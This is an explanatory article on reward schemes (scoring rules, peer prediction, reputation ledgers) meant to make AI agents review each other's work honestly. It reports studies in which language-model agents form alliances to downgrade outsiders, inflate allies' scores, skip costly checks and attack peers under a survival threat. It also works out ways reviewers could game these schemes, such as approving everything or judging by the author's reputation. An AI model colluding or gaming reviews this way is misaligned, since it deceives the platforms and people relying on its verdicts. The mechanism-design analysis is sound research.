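# Incentives for honest reporting among cooperating AI agents

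## The reporting problem and the rewards proposed for it

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks with little human supervision. Agents increasingly work in teams, where one agent often has to judge whether another's work is good enough to use. The judging agent may gain by giving a false verdict. The aim of research on incentives for honest reporting is to find rewards and penalties under which an agent does better by reporting what it found. Most of the tools come from game theory and from older research on reputation systems, such as the ratings that buyers and sellers give each other on eBay.

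The research assumes that agents are self-interested, in that each pursues the goals of its own user or owner. Nobody controls all the agents on an open market, so they can't all be trained to care about the whole team, though that would be simpler. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*, therefore excludes from funding any work that has agents share rewards or requires control over every agent's design and training.

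### Agents that review each other's code

Suppose agents write and review software on a platform. Agent A submits a change to a program (a pull request). The platform sends the change to agent B, which reads the code, perhaps runs it, and approves or rejects it. If B approves, the change goes into the program and A earns a payment. A and B may later swap roles or work together on a larger job.

Something close to this already happens on GitHub, the main public site for sharing software projects. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.83 million pull requests by AI coding agents from January 2024 to mid-April 2026. An AI product reviewed at least 248,641 of them. Usually the product reviewed its own output, but in 45,269 cases a different product reviewed it. The number of pull requests reviewed by a different product grew from 57 in the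 first quarter of 2025 to 25,492 in the third. The data don't measure whether the verdicts were correct, and a human may have looked at the same change. But human checking seems limited. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarizes findings by Duma and colleagues that many AI-written pull requests get no review at all, and that the humans who do take part often steer the agent instead of examining the code independently.

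The imagined platform adds payments and rankings to this picture. Suppose B runs A's change and sees it corrupt a file. That observation is B's private signal, meaning what B has observed about the work and nobody else can see directly. B's verdict is a report, which is one agent's statement about the quality of another agent's work, and an agent that makes a report is an evaluator. The ground truth is the actual quality of the change, which may become known a month later, when users lose files, or never. B's signal can mislead, since the fault may lie in B's own test setup, so an honest report can be wrong. A report is honest if it matches the signal and accurate if it matches the ground truth. A platform can at best measure accuracy, because it can't see the signal directly.

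Agents A and B form a coalition when they take on a job together and share the result. An agent's credit is its share of the reward for joint work, whether in points, tokens or money.

### Why an evaluator might report falsely

B may approve A's faulty change because they are partners and B will receive part of A's payment as credit. B may also reject a sound change because A is competing with it for a contract. Scientists face the same temptation when they review papers for a conference to which they have submitted their own. *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (2018) points out that low scores for competing papers can raise a reviewer's own chance of acceptance. If reviewers give ratings, a reviewer that cares only about the position of its own work does best to give everything it receives the lowest possible score, according to *Catch Me if I Can* (2020). If reviewers must rank the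 submissions instead, the best lie depends on how the reviewer's own work compares with the rest, so no fixed rule of that kind works.

Language-model agents act on both motives, at least when the opportunity is obvious. In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a conference at which 50 agents in the same field were both authors and reviewers for ten rounds. Each reviewer was told the honest score for a paper and could report it, mark a rival's paper two levels down, or give an ally's paper the top score. A dishonest score carried a 1% risk of an audit and a suspension. Some agents belonged to alliances of five. Under two different submission rules, alliance members running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 75% and 80% of their opportunities to mark outsiders down, compared with 12% and 20% for agents without an alliance. With Qwen3.7-Flash, the rates were 30% and 32%,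 compared with 13% and 11%. In both model families, members gave allies the top score more than 90% of the time.

Self-interest apparently explains only part of the dishonesty. When Li and colleagues told DeepSeek alliance members to count only their own papers, the members still marked outsiders down 39% of the time, against 12% for the others. This is a problem for any scheme that works through payoffs. However, the prompts spelled out the dishonest options, so the experiment measured how willing the agents were to choose a lie they were offered, not how likely they were to invent one.

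The problem appeared much milder in a simulated trading firm. In *Language–Action Decoupling*, Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026) had pairs of traders take positions on a private signal that was right with probability 0.7, then report those positions to a manager. The manager never saw the true positions and divided money between the traders based on their reports. The traders misstated their positions in 4 of 1,200 decisions. This result offers little reassurance, because all the agents ran on one model from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B, the traders were describing their own positions rather than somebody else's work, and the study did not establish that lying would have benefited the traders.

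Another reason for B to misreport is that checking takes effort. Suppose that running the full tests costs B 2 credits, that catching the fault is worth 10 credits to the project, and that B receives a tenth of the project's gains. The check is worth doing for the project, but B would spend 2 credits to earn 1. Economists call this moral hazard. If a check raises the team's output by ΔY at cost κ, and the agent's share of the output is α, the team wants the check whenever ΔY > κ, but the agent gains from it only when αΔY > κ. If an agent skips the tests and approves anyway, its report is not based on any signal.

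Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game around this gap. Each agent could keep a small reward or pay to uncover a hidden danger in another agent's task and then post a warning. Team success was worth 0.50. As the price of a check rose from 0.15 to 0.40, GPT-5.6 Sol's checking rate fell from 98.9% to 4.4%. In a variant with scripted partners, which isolated the private payoff, Claude Opus 4.8 paid for the check in 46.3% of the decisions where doing so left it worse off, and Claude Fable 5 in 97.9%, although both calculated the payoffs correctly. In the full game, however, Fable 5's checking rate had already dropped to 5.6% at a price of 0.15. An agent that skipped the check had nothing to post, so the results concern neglected effort and not false verdicts. They do suggest that a platform cannot rely on agents to review carefully out of goodwill when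 doing so lowers their own reward.

Competition also seems to do more damage where no ground truth exists. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told four leading models of the time that only the winner of a debate would stay on the platform. With this threat, a score for behaviour such as exaggerating one's own contribution and attacking peers rose from 0.07 to 0.19 on factual questions and from 0.27 to 1.18 on persuasive essays, so the persuasive task alone does not explain the higher score. For B, a verdict on whether the code runs would therefore be safer than one on whether the design is elegant.

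### Good workers and good judges

A platform can use two histories to decide which reviewers to believe. The performance record stores how well an agent did its tasks, such as what share of B's own changes worked. The reporting record stores how accurate B's reports about others were. The platform can use either or both to compute a reputation score, a number that possible partners see.

Every agent that works builds up a performance record, which could serve both purposes, but the record is only a partial guide to how well the agent judges answers. *S2J* (2025), a study of models that grade answers, found that better problem-solvers were also better judges. But the same models often misjudged answers to problems that they could solve themselves, which the paper calls the solve-to-judge gap. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*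 (2026) describes the link as strong but incomplete. One model solved a word problem and then identified the wrong step as the error in a faulty solution to it. Other models failed a problem and still assessed the solution correctly.

Outside mathematics, the link between a model's capability and its ability to judge can disappear. In tests of models as judges of safety, *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that no general capability consistently predicted judging ability. Tiny-Aya came first on a Korean knowledge test and last as a judge of safety in Korean. A plausible reason is that checking a calculation mostly means redoing it, while judging safety depends on standards that a capable model may not share. Code review probably involves both kinds of checking.

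An agent's performance record measures its skill, so it won't reveal an agent that judges well but lies. Its record of past reports might, but that record is easy to misread. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), twelve models answered 420 questions and scored one another, with nothing to gain from a false score. Some still scored much more harshly than others, and most rated their own answers higher than their peers did. A long run of low scores from B may therefore be sabotage, or B may just be strict. The peer scores were still informative. On TruthfulQA, a test with known answers, their correlation with accuracy was 0.90, compared with 0.54 for the models' ratings of themselves.

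The same choice arose in older reputation systems. PeerTrust, a 2004 design described in *Decentralized Trust Management* (2019), came in two versions. One weighted each rater's feedback by the rater's own trust score, so a good trading partner was treated as a reliable rater. The other weighted feedback by how closely the rater's ratings resembled those of the participant consulting the system. This second weighting is closer to using a rater's reporting record, but it measures agreement, and two participants can agree without either being accurate.

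### The scheme of Hu and colleagues

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, combine several rewards for honest reports in one scheme. Records sit on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can alter, and smart contracts, programs that run on the ledger, apply the rules automatically. An agent's reputation score draws on its completion rate, its timeliness, the resources it contributes and the feedback of its peers. The weights depend on the task, and recent results count for more than old ones. After each task the agents report on one another, with these consequences:

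| | Honest report | False report, once detected |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Possible payment | Loss of stake (a deposit) |
| Reputation | Score rises | Score falls |
| Future work | Preferential access to coalitions, more tasks | Eventual exclusion from coalitions |

Hu and colleagues add that consistent honesty strengthens "cumulative trust records", which amplify the benefits. On the code platform, if B's rejections kept proving right, B would be invited first to the better projects. They do not explain how an accumulating record fits with a score that discounts the past.

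The paper argues that repetition leads the agents to a Nash equilibrium in which everyone reports honestly. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. A scheme is incentive compatible if honest reporting by every agent is such an equilibrium. Checking the paper's claim requires the payoff matrix, the table of what each agent earns from each combination of choices. The paper mentions one but does not print it.

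A rough calculation shows what it would have to contain. Let g be what B gains from a false report, h the value of the rewards for an honest one, and L the value of everything B loses if the platform punishes it. The platform punishes a false report with probability p and, by mistake, an honest one with probability f. Punishment also costs B the reward h, while a liar who escapes looks honest and collects it. Honesty then pays better only if

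(p − f)(h + L) > g.

Larger rewards and penalties thus help only as far as the platform can tell false reports from honest ones. If it punishes both equally often, no reward is large enough. At the 1% audit rate in the simulation by Li and colleagues, h + L would have to exceed 100 times the gain from lying, even if the platform never punished an honest report.

The scheme is least specific about detection. Its arbitration contract compares signed transactions, task outcomes and messages with fixed rules to detect missed deadlines, work outside an agent's declared abilities, or contradictory statements. These checks would not reveal that B saw the corrupted file and approved the change anyway, and the ledger would record B's false approval just as it would a true one. If the truth never becomes known, a platform would need a substitute such as peer prediction, which rewards a report according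 to how well it predicts other agents' reports. Even an incentive-compatible scheme may have equilibria other than honest reporting. If reviewers earn more by agreeing with each other, approving everything can be as stable as reporting honestly.

The scheme also combines both kinds of record into one reputation score. B could make up for a few false reviews by delivering its own code on time. Because peer feedback also counts towards the score, A and B have a reason to trade favourable reviews.

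The experiments do not show whether the rewards work. Hu and colleagues had eight agents cooperate on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and reported 17.1% higher accuracy than the best alternative arrangement. Their detector of malicious behaviour beat two standard methods by 16.5% and 19.2% on average in F1, a measure that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. Neither experiment varied the rewards or counted how many reports were honest, so only the argument supports the claim about equilibrium. A direct test would run the same agents on the same tasks with and without the rewards, and compare their reports with signals the experimenter had planted.

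*Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* (2026) proposes a similar plan for scientific reviewing, in which reviewers earn credits. It proposes network analysis and random audits to counter rings of colluding reviewers, and expiry dates and caps to limit hoarding of credits. Against Sybil attacks, in which one party operates many identities, it relies on researchers' registered identifiers and confirmation from their institutions. Software agents have no such institutions to vouch for them, and an agent's owner may be able to start another copy in seconds.

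## Paying for reports that nobody can check

If the truth about a change eventually comes out, the platform can compare it with B's report and pay B for accuracy. If it never does, the only other evidence is what other reviewers say about the same change. Economists and computer scientists have worked out several ways to base B's payment on those other reports.

Suppose that 70% of the changes on the code platform are sound. A reviewer sees a "good" signal with probability 0.9 when a change is sound and, because the tests sometimes miss faults, with probability 0.2 when it is faulty. Reviewers' errors are independent of one another. By Bayes' rule, B should believe that a change is sound with probability 0.913 after a "good" signal and 0.226 after a "bad" one.

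### When the truth comes out later

Let B state a probability q that the change is sound, and let users discover the truth a month later. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, B earns ln q points if the change was sound and ln(1 − q) if it was faulty. Both numbers are negative, and they come closer to zero the more probability B gave to what actually happened. If B really believes that the change is sound with probability p, its expected score is

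p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The derivative of the expected score with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which equals zero only at q = p. The second derivative is negative everywhere, so B maximises its expected score by stating what it believes. After a "bad" signal, B's expected score is −0.53 if it honestly states 0.226, compared with −1.91 if it pretends to have seen "good" and states 0.913.

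A scoring rule with this property is strictly proper. Simpler rules often lack it. If the platform paid q points for a sound change and 1 − q for a faulty one, B would do best to claim certainty whenever it thought one outcome more likely than the other. The quadratic rule is also strictly proper. It pays twice the probability that B gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all B's probabilities. Its penalties are limited, whereas the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the probability B gave to the actual outcome approaches zero, and an agent with a small balance could not pay it.

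The platform doesn't need to learn the truth about every change. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 payment schemes, points out that a proper rule stays proper when multiplied by a constant, and the chance of a later check is such a constant. Honesty therefore remains B's best choice even if the truth comes out for one change in ten. Getting B to run the tests is more expensive. Without running them, B can only state 0.7, which earns −0.61 points on average, compared with −0.37 if it runs them. If the tests cost 2 credits, a point must be worth more than 8.3 credits for B to gain by running them when the truth always comes out, and more than 83 when it comes out one time in ten.

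All this assumes that B is risk neutral, meaning it cares only about its average earnings. It also assumes that the truth becomes known whatever B reports, which is doubtful in code review. If B rejects a change, it never goes into the program, and no user can discover that it would have worked. Lehmann describes a related problem with bankruptcy forecasts. A forecaster who expects no payment from a bankrupt firm has an incentive to report the risk as zero. A reviewer paid by a project would have the same incentive if a fault could make the project fail.

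### Paying for agreement

When reports can't be checked against the truth, the simplest method is to pay two reviewers if they say the same thing. Researchers call this output agreement. Its best-known use is the ESP Game, which von Ahn and Dabbish introduced in 2004. Two players see the same image, type labels for it, and score when their labels match. Waggoner and Chen note in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* that such games have done very well in practice, even though they seem to need none of the assumptions that more elaborate methods require.

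The platform could send each change to a second reviewer, C, and pay each reviewer 1 credit if their verdicts match. If both are honest, they both approve with probability 0.579 and both reject with probability 0.199, so each earns 0.778 credits on average. Honesty is an equilibrium here. If C is honest and B gets a "bad" signal, C will reject with probability 0.64, so B does best by rejecting too. But if both reviewers approve everything without looking, each earns 1 credit every time and saves the cost of the tests, and neither can gain by deviating alone. This is an uninformative equilibrium, a stable pattern in which all evaluators ignore their signals.

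If authors make fewer faulty changes, honest reporting can stop being an equilibrium. Suppose that 90% of changes are sound and B sees a fault. B's signal could easily be mistaken, so B expects an honest C to see "good" and approve with probability 0.57. B therefore does better by approving, even though it believes the change may well be faulty. In this example, honesty stops being B's best response once about 86% of changes are sound. Payment for agreement thus discourages reports of faults where faults are rare, which is where those reports would be most informative to the platform.

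The ESP Game avoids much of this trouble because most of its labels describe things that everybody can see. Lehmann gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but should type "lynx", because a partner is unlikely to know the exact species. A reviewer likewise gets no reward for knowledge that no other reviewer has, such as an obscure way to make a program fail.

### Paying for a prediction of the other report

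Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, corrected the bias towards the expected answer, and their method gave peer prediction its name. B still reports only "approve" or "reject". The platform turns the report into a forecast of C's report and applies a proper scoring rule to the forecast. It works as follows:

1. The platform starts from the known probabilities: how often changes are sound, and how often reviewers see "good" in each case.
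2. B reports. If B rejects, the platform calculates that an honest C would approve with probability 0.358. If B approves, the figure is 0.839.
3. C reports on the same change without seeing B's report.
4. B earns the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to C's actual report.

These are B's points:

| | C approves | C rejects |
|---|---|---|
| B approves | −0.18 | −1.83 |
| B rejects | −1.03 | −0.44 |

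After a "bad" signal, B expects C to approve with probability 0.358. An honest rejection therefore earns 0.358 × (−1.03) + 0.642 × (−0.44), or about −0.65. A false approval earns 0.358 × (−0.18) + 0.642 × (−1.83), or about −1.24. The false approval earns less because of the large penalty for approving a change that C rejects. If 90% of changes are sound and the platform recalculates the table to match, an honest rejection after a "bad" signal still earns more than a false approval (−0.68 compared with −0.99), even though C will probably approve.

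The method works only if B's signal changes what B expects C to report, a condition that Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. They show that if reviewers all observe the same product with independent errors, the condition fails only by coincidence. A platform can still violate it by scoring reports against the wrong quantity. In Koren's *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a team of AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 drafted a peer-prediction scheme for honest grading, then rejected it in their own reviewing step. The scheme scored each grader against a quantity constructed to be independent of that grader's signal, so a grader who always gave the same mark would do at least as well as an honest one.

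The platform can offset negative points by adding a constant, which doesn't change which report is best. It can also multiply all the points to pay for effort. Against an honest C, B earns an average of −0.69 points if it approves without looking and −0.51 if it runs the tests and reports honestly. With tests that cost 2 credits, a point must be worth just over 11 credits to make running them worthwhile.

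Miller and colleagues suggest using the same multiplier against conflicts of interest. Suppose B also receives 5 credits whenever it approves A's work, because the two are partners. A point must then be worth nearly 20 credits before B does better by testing the work and reporting honestly than by approving it untested. The platform has to guess how large such outside gains might be, because B will not disclose them. Most later theory assumes that reviewers have no such gains. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, state that peer prediction rules out reviewers who care about their reports for any reason other than the payment. In Li and colleagues' simulations, members of alliances marked outsiders down, which would violate that assumption.

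Somebody also has to fund the payments. With at least three reviewers, the platform can charge B's score to a reviewer whose report didn't affect it, so the payments sum to zero and nobody's incentives change. But if all reviewers are equally skilled, each one's expected gain is then zero, which leaves nothing to cover the cost of the tests. A reviewer with less precise signals than the rest loses on average and would prefer not to take part.

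If reviewers report one after another, the platform can score each against the next, but it has nobody to score the last one against. The last reviewer therefore has no reason to be honest, which removes the previous reviewer's reason to be honest, and so on back to the first. Miller and colleagues propose having the final few reviewers report simultaneously and scoring them in a ring. For example, the platform could score the eighth reviewer against the ninth, the ninth against the tenth, and the tenth against the eighth.

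### What the platform and the reviewers must already know

The most demanding assumption is that the platform and all the reviewers start from the same prior probabilities. Suppose the platform applies the table above, but B knows from experience that 95% of this particular author's changes are sound. After a "bad" signal, B expects C to approve with probability 0.69. Rejecting then earns −0.85 and approving earns −0.68, so B scores higher by lying. Miller and colleagues would let reviewers report such private knowledge separately, preferably before they look at the work. That fixes the scoring, but reviewers must then answer questions about probabilities rather than just give a one-word verdict.

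Real signals also carry more information than "good" or "bad". B may have some suspicion that a change will fail on old machines, and must decide how much suspicion justifies a rejection. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) models reviewers who see a number and approve when it exceeds a threshold. Under several well-known schemes, only some thresholds are equilibria, and some of those are unstable, so a small shift in what others do pushes reviewers further from the equilibrium. The meaning of "approve" can then change slowly without anyone intending to lie.

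Even when every assumption holds, the uninformative equilibria remain, in which reviewers ignore the code. Each reviewer earns −0.18 points on every change if both always approve, and −0.44 if both always reject. Honest reviewers average −0.51, so they score lower than in either of these equilibria, even before subtracting the effort of running the tests.

Shnayder and colleagues cite a 2005 result that with two reviewers, one task, two possible signals and no questions beyond the verdict itself, any incentive-compatible scheme has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more than honesty. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that with more reviewers, a small modification can make honesty pay more than every other equilibrium. But according to Shnayder and colleagues, that result needs a known prior and reports from a large number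 of agents. A code platform would seldom want that many agents to read the same change.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways to work without a known prior. The platform can have each reviewer judge several tasks or ask reviewers what they expect others to say.

### Comparing reports on unrelated changes

Reviewers that always approve give matching verdicts even on unrelated changes. Dasgupta and Ghosh used this fact in 2013 to remove the advantage of always approving. In their scheme, which Shnayder and colleagues describe and extend, B and C both review one change, B alone reviews a second, and C alone reviews a third. Each earns 1 credit if their verdicts on the shared change match. Each loses 1 credit if B's verdict on the second change matches C's verdict on the third. The reviewers don't know which change will count as the shared one.

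Honest reviewers agree on the shared change with probability 0.778. On unrelated changes they agree only by chance, with probability 0.69² + 0.31² = 0.572. Their average payment is the difference, 0.206. Reviewers that always approve agree with probability 1 in both cases, so they earn 0. Reviewers that toss coins also earn 0. If B stops looking at the changes while C stays honest, B's expected payment is again 0, so B cannot profit from C's work.

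The subtraction also removes the penalty for reporting rare faults. When 90% of changes are sound, an honest C rejects 17% of the time overall. After a "bad" signal, B expects C to reject 43% of the time, which is less than half but two and a half times the usual rate, and the scheme rewards the excess. However, the average payment for honesty falls to 0.088, so the platform must scale it up more to cover the cost of the same tests.

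Shnayder and colleagues call the scheme strongly truthful, meaning that two honest reviewers earn more than they would under any other pair of strategies, except those that only relabel the signals. For example, if both reviewers reported "reject" for every "good" signal and "approve" for every "bad" one, they would also earn 0.206. A platform would probably notice this, because most working programs would be rejected. The proof covers the case of two possible signals, and *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) adds the condition that the signals of every pair of reviewers must be positively correlated.

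Reviews often have more than two grades. If B thinks a change deserves 4 out of 5, C is also more likely than usual to give it a 3 or a 5, and a scheme that credits only exact matches ignores this. Shnayder and colleagues found that grades on a large online course platform broke the condition under which the Dasgupta and Ghosh scheme extends to many signals. Their alternative, the correlated agreement mechanism, starts from the matrix

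Δᵢⱼ = P(B sees i and C sees j) − P(B sees i) × P(C sees j).

An entry is positive if the two signals occur together more often than they would by chance. The platform pays 1 credit when the two reports on a shared task fall on a positive entry, and subtracts 1 credit when two reports on unrelated tasks fall on one. In the code example, the diagonal entries are 0.103 and the others are −0.103, so the platform pays only for exact matches.

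The designer needs only the signs of the entries, not their sizes. The guarantee, which Shnayder and colleagues call informed truthfulness, is a little weaker. No strategy pays more than honesty, and every strategy that ignores the signal pays strictly less, but some dishonest strategies may pay the same. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives the condition for ruling out such ties: no two rows and no two columns of the sign matrix may be identical. If "minor flaw" and "serious flaw" had the same pattern of signs, B would earn the same for either report and would have no reason to choose carefully between them.

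If the signs are unknown, the platform can estimate them from reports on many tasks, but the guarantee then holds only approximately. In both versions, each task must be drawn independently from the same pool. A reviewer either makes the full effort and gets a signal or does neither.

Reviewers can defeat the subtraction by using the same shortcut. Suppose half the changes come from authors with a high reputation score. B and C approve everything from those authors and reject everything else, without opening a single file. They always agree on a shared change, and they agree on unrelated ones half the time, so each earns 0.5, more than twice what honest reviewing pays. They don't need to have discussed it. The platform could draw the comparison changes from authors with similar scores, but reviewers might then use length or tidy formatting as the shortcut instead. The proofs of truthfulness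 don't cover this case because they assume each reviewer has only one signal, which takes effort to get.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves the objection formally. No mechanism can guarantee that honest reporting of the costly signal is Pareto dominant, i.e. that no other equilibrium would leave some reviewer better off and none worse off. The paper instead recommends checking a random fraction of the reports against the truth. On the code platform, someone trustworthy would thoroughly test some of the changes, including rejected ones, and the platform would pay for the reports on those changes with a proper scoring rule. B could then profit from the author's reputation only to the extent that it reveals something about the code. I expect a mixed scheme to be the practical choice wherever such checks are possible, though their price rises steeply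 as they become rarer.

### Asking reviewers what others will say

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes the other way to work without a known prior. Each reviewer gives a verdict and predicts what share of the others will approve. The method gives high scores to verdicts that are more common than the group predicted.

In the code example, a reviewer that saw "good" predicts 84% approval and one that saw "bad" predicts 36%. Suppose the change is faulty, so that about 80% of a large group see "bad". The average prediction is then 45% approval and 55% rejection. Honest rejections score well because they make up 80% of the reports, far more than the group predicted. An honest reviewer in the minority also expects to do better by telling the truth, because its own signal leads it to expect more reviewers to agree with it than the rest of the group predicts.

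The reviewers must still share a prior, although the platform no longer has to know it. The original method also needs many reviewers. Later versions work with two or three, but Lehmann notes that this family of methods still has dishonest equilibria that pay at least as much as honesty.

In most experiments with the truth serum, researchers told people that honesty would maximise their reward but did not explain the scoring, so they tested the effect of this assurance rather than of the scoring rule. In one experiment, by Weaver and Prelec (2013), people asked how much of their earnings they would hypothetically donate said 77%, while people who actually had to donate gave 44%. With the assurance, the hypothetical answer fell to 47%. Lehmann concludes that the assurance works whether or not a scoring rule backs it. But the assurance can be false, since honesty maximises the reward only if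 the others are honest too.

### Side payments among software agents

*An Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanism* (Jurca and Faltings, 2003) describes a scheme designed for software agents from the start. The agents meet in pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Before a meeting, each agent buys its partner's record from a broker. Afterwards it can sell the broker a report on what the partner did, but the broker pays only if the report matches the next one about the same partner. These payments use a separate currency, and an agent that runs out of it can no longer use the service.

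This is output agreement applied over time, and it needs no prior and almost no calculation. It does require that an agent that has just cooperated is more likely than not to cooperate next time, and that one that has just cheated is more likely than not to cheat again. Jurca and Faltings prove that if a partner instead cooperates with a fixed, known probability, no payment that depends on later reports can produce honesty, because those reports don't depend on what happened today.

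Code review may well be closer to the second case. If each of A's changes is sound with probability 0.7, independently of the others, the next reviewer will approve 69% of the time whatever B saw, so B does best by always approving. Jurca and Faltings also argue that honesty is an equilibrium when reporters know nothing about the partner's behaviour. That assumption is hard to reconcile with a scheme in which every reporter has just bought the partner's record.

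Jurca and Faltings tested the scheme in a simulation with 5,000 agents and ten brokers. One agent in ten always lied, and another one in ten lied half the time. The liars earned less for their reports and eventually lost access to the service. This matched a calculation that honest reports should earn more as long as fewer than half of all reports are false. However, the simulated agents fitted the theory's conditions. An agent that had cooperated did so again with probability 0.88, and one that had cheated did so again with probability 0.60. The lying was also fixed in advance, so the simulation doesn't show that agents free to choose would have settled on honesty. Jurca and Faltings acknowledge that two colluding agents could defeat the scheme.

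### What people did under these payments

Whether people really drift towards uninformative equilibria is a question for experiments. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for a game about Halloween. Each player secretly received one of two kinds of candy from a house and then claimed to have received either kind. The candy was evidence about the type of house, so players' signals were correlated. Groups played for 20 or 30 rounds and saw a summary of one another's past claims, but could not talk. The payment rules, in dollars, gave these results:

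| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Result by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Matching claims pay 1.50 for M&M's, 1.20 for gummy bears | 0.91 | 46% of groups all claimed M&M's |
| Matching claims pay 1.50 for either | 0.98 | 36% of groups all claimed gummy bears |
| Four players; identical claims are not an equilibrium | 0.90 | No group settled on honesty |
| Four players; identical claims pay only 0.15 | 0.50 | No group settled on honesty |
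| Flat 0.90, playing alone | 0.90 | Two thirds of players were honest throughout |

Under the first two rules, about 5% of groups or fewer ended in the honest equilibrium. Under the second rule, players settled on claiming gummy bears, which were slightly more common, even though neither candy paid more. Some explained afterwards that they had done so deliberately. The third rule removed the attraction of identical claims, and players stopped making them but did not become honest. More than half used a strategy close to guessing at random.

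The comparison with flat pay is less damning than it looks. Honesty took the players no effort, and lying under flat pay gained them nothing, whereas a reviewer has to run tests and may have a partner to please. Lehmann also points out that repeated play with the same people made coordination easy. But reviewers on a code platform could also meet repeatedly and read each other's verdicts, so that part of the experiment is realistic enough to worry about.

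These payments worked better in other experiments. Shnayder and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Faltings and colleagues in which uninformative equilibria did not appear to be a problem, possibly because there were many answers to coordinate on. Lehmann reports that a related method led to small but significant improvements in data quality, both among students grading one another in a real class and among online workers.

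The payments may help most by increasing effort. In an experiment on peer betting, in which people bet on what others will answer, participants could do an extra unpaid task to get evidence before choosing between two boxes. Lehmann reports that people in the peer betting group did the task more often than people on flat pay, though less often than people who bet on the true answer, and that the extra evidence made their choices more accurate. This is a better test than most because the researchers explained the rewards in full and never hinted that honesty was best.

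The choice of reference also seems to matter. Karger and colleagues (2021) paid 1,284 people for ten forecasts. They told some of them that they would earn the most by matching the forecasts of a separate team of proven forecasters. This group was significantly more accurate than people who received flat pay, and not significantly less accurate than people whose forecasts were scored against the truth. A platform could do the same by comparing B's reports with those of reviewers who already have good reporting records, as long as B cannot predict their reports without examining the code.

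Lehmann judges the evidence to be limited and weak overall, and blames the complexity of the methods, because people cannot respond to incentives they don't understand. Software agents may understand the incentives better, but an agent that understands why honesty is rewarded can also work out that approving everything earns more. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models.

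## Scoring the reports of language models

The payment rules covered so far mostly need a short list of possible reports, such as "approve" and "reject". A language model reviewing code usually writes several paragraphs, and two reviewers almost never write the same ones. Nobody has a table showing how often any two reviews occur together. But a language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so it can be used to estimate how likely two reviews are to occur together. Qiu and colleagues use these probabilities to apply peer prediction to free text.

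### How the score works

Several participant models answer the same question independently. In each round, the method scores one participant, called the source, by how much its answer helps to predict the answer of another participant, the target. A separate model, the expert, makes the prediction:

1. The expert reads three earlier questions with the answers that the source and the target gave, so it can learn how the two tend to answer.
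2. It reads the new question and the source's answer. The program then calculates the probability that the expert assigns to the target's actual answer.
3. The program repeats the calculation without the source's answers.
4. The source earns log Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

All participants take turns as source and target, and each one's final score is its average score as a source. Targets earn nothing, but a participant doesn't know which role its answer will fill. The expert can earn the logarithms of its own two forecasts, which gives it a reason to forecast honestly. The experiments left out this reward and used ordinary small models as experts.

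On the code platform, where 70% of changes are sound, an expert that knew all the probabilities would give B these points:

| | C approves | C rejects |
|---|---|---|
| B approves | 0.20 | −0.66 |
| B rejects | −0.66 | 0.73 |

Honest reviewers average 0.11 points, which is the mutual information between the two reviews, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. B cannot raise this average by distorting or withholding its signal. If B and C approve everything and the expert knows this, the expert predicts approval with certainty whether or not it sees B's review, so both reviewers score 0. Under the scheme of Miller and colleagues, approving everything scored higher than honest reviewing.

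The improvement depends on the expert noticing what the reviewers are doing. If the expert still expected honest reviews, B and C would each earn 0.20 for approving everything, nearly twice the average for honest reviewing. The three earlier questions give the expert some chance to notice, but not a large one.

### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, though the platform doesn't need to know it. According to the theorem, honest answers and forecasts then form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected score. The proof of the second claim covers only the participants, however, and experts would score higher if every answer were predictable, for instance if all reviewers approved everything.

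Models trained on different data are unlikely to share a prior, so the second theorem lets priors vary. It assumes that each agent's prior is an independent draw from the same population, and that two constants limit the variation. I₀ limits how strongly any prior links one participant's answer to another's, and L₀ limits how much two priors can disagree about the probability of an answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, no agent can then gain more than ε by being the only one to deviate from honesty, as long as the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

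16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ),

where |A| is the number of possible answers. The theorem applies to a variant of the method that averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms.

If I₀ and L₀ are both 1, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts for a question with four possible answers. For free text of up to 1,023 characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. Smaller groups may also work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But the main experiments used four participants and one expert, so the theorem can't explain their results.

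Neither theorem accounts for the effort of finding the answer, which the code platform would have to pay for. Both cover only deviations by a single agent, so they don't rule out collusion.

### Repairing a deceptive model

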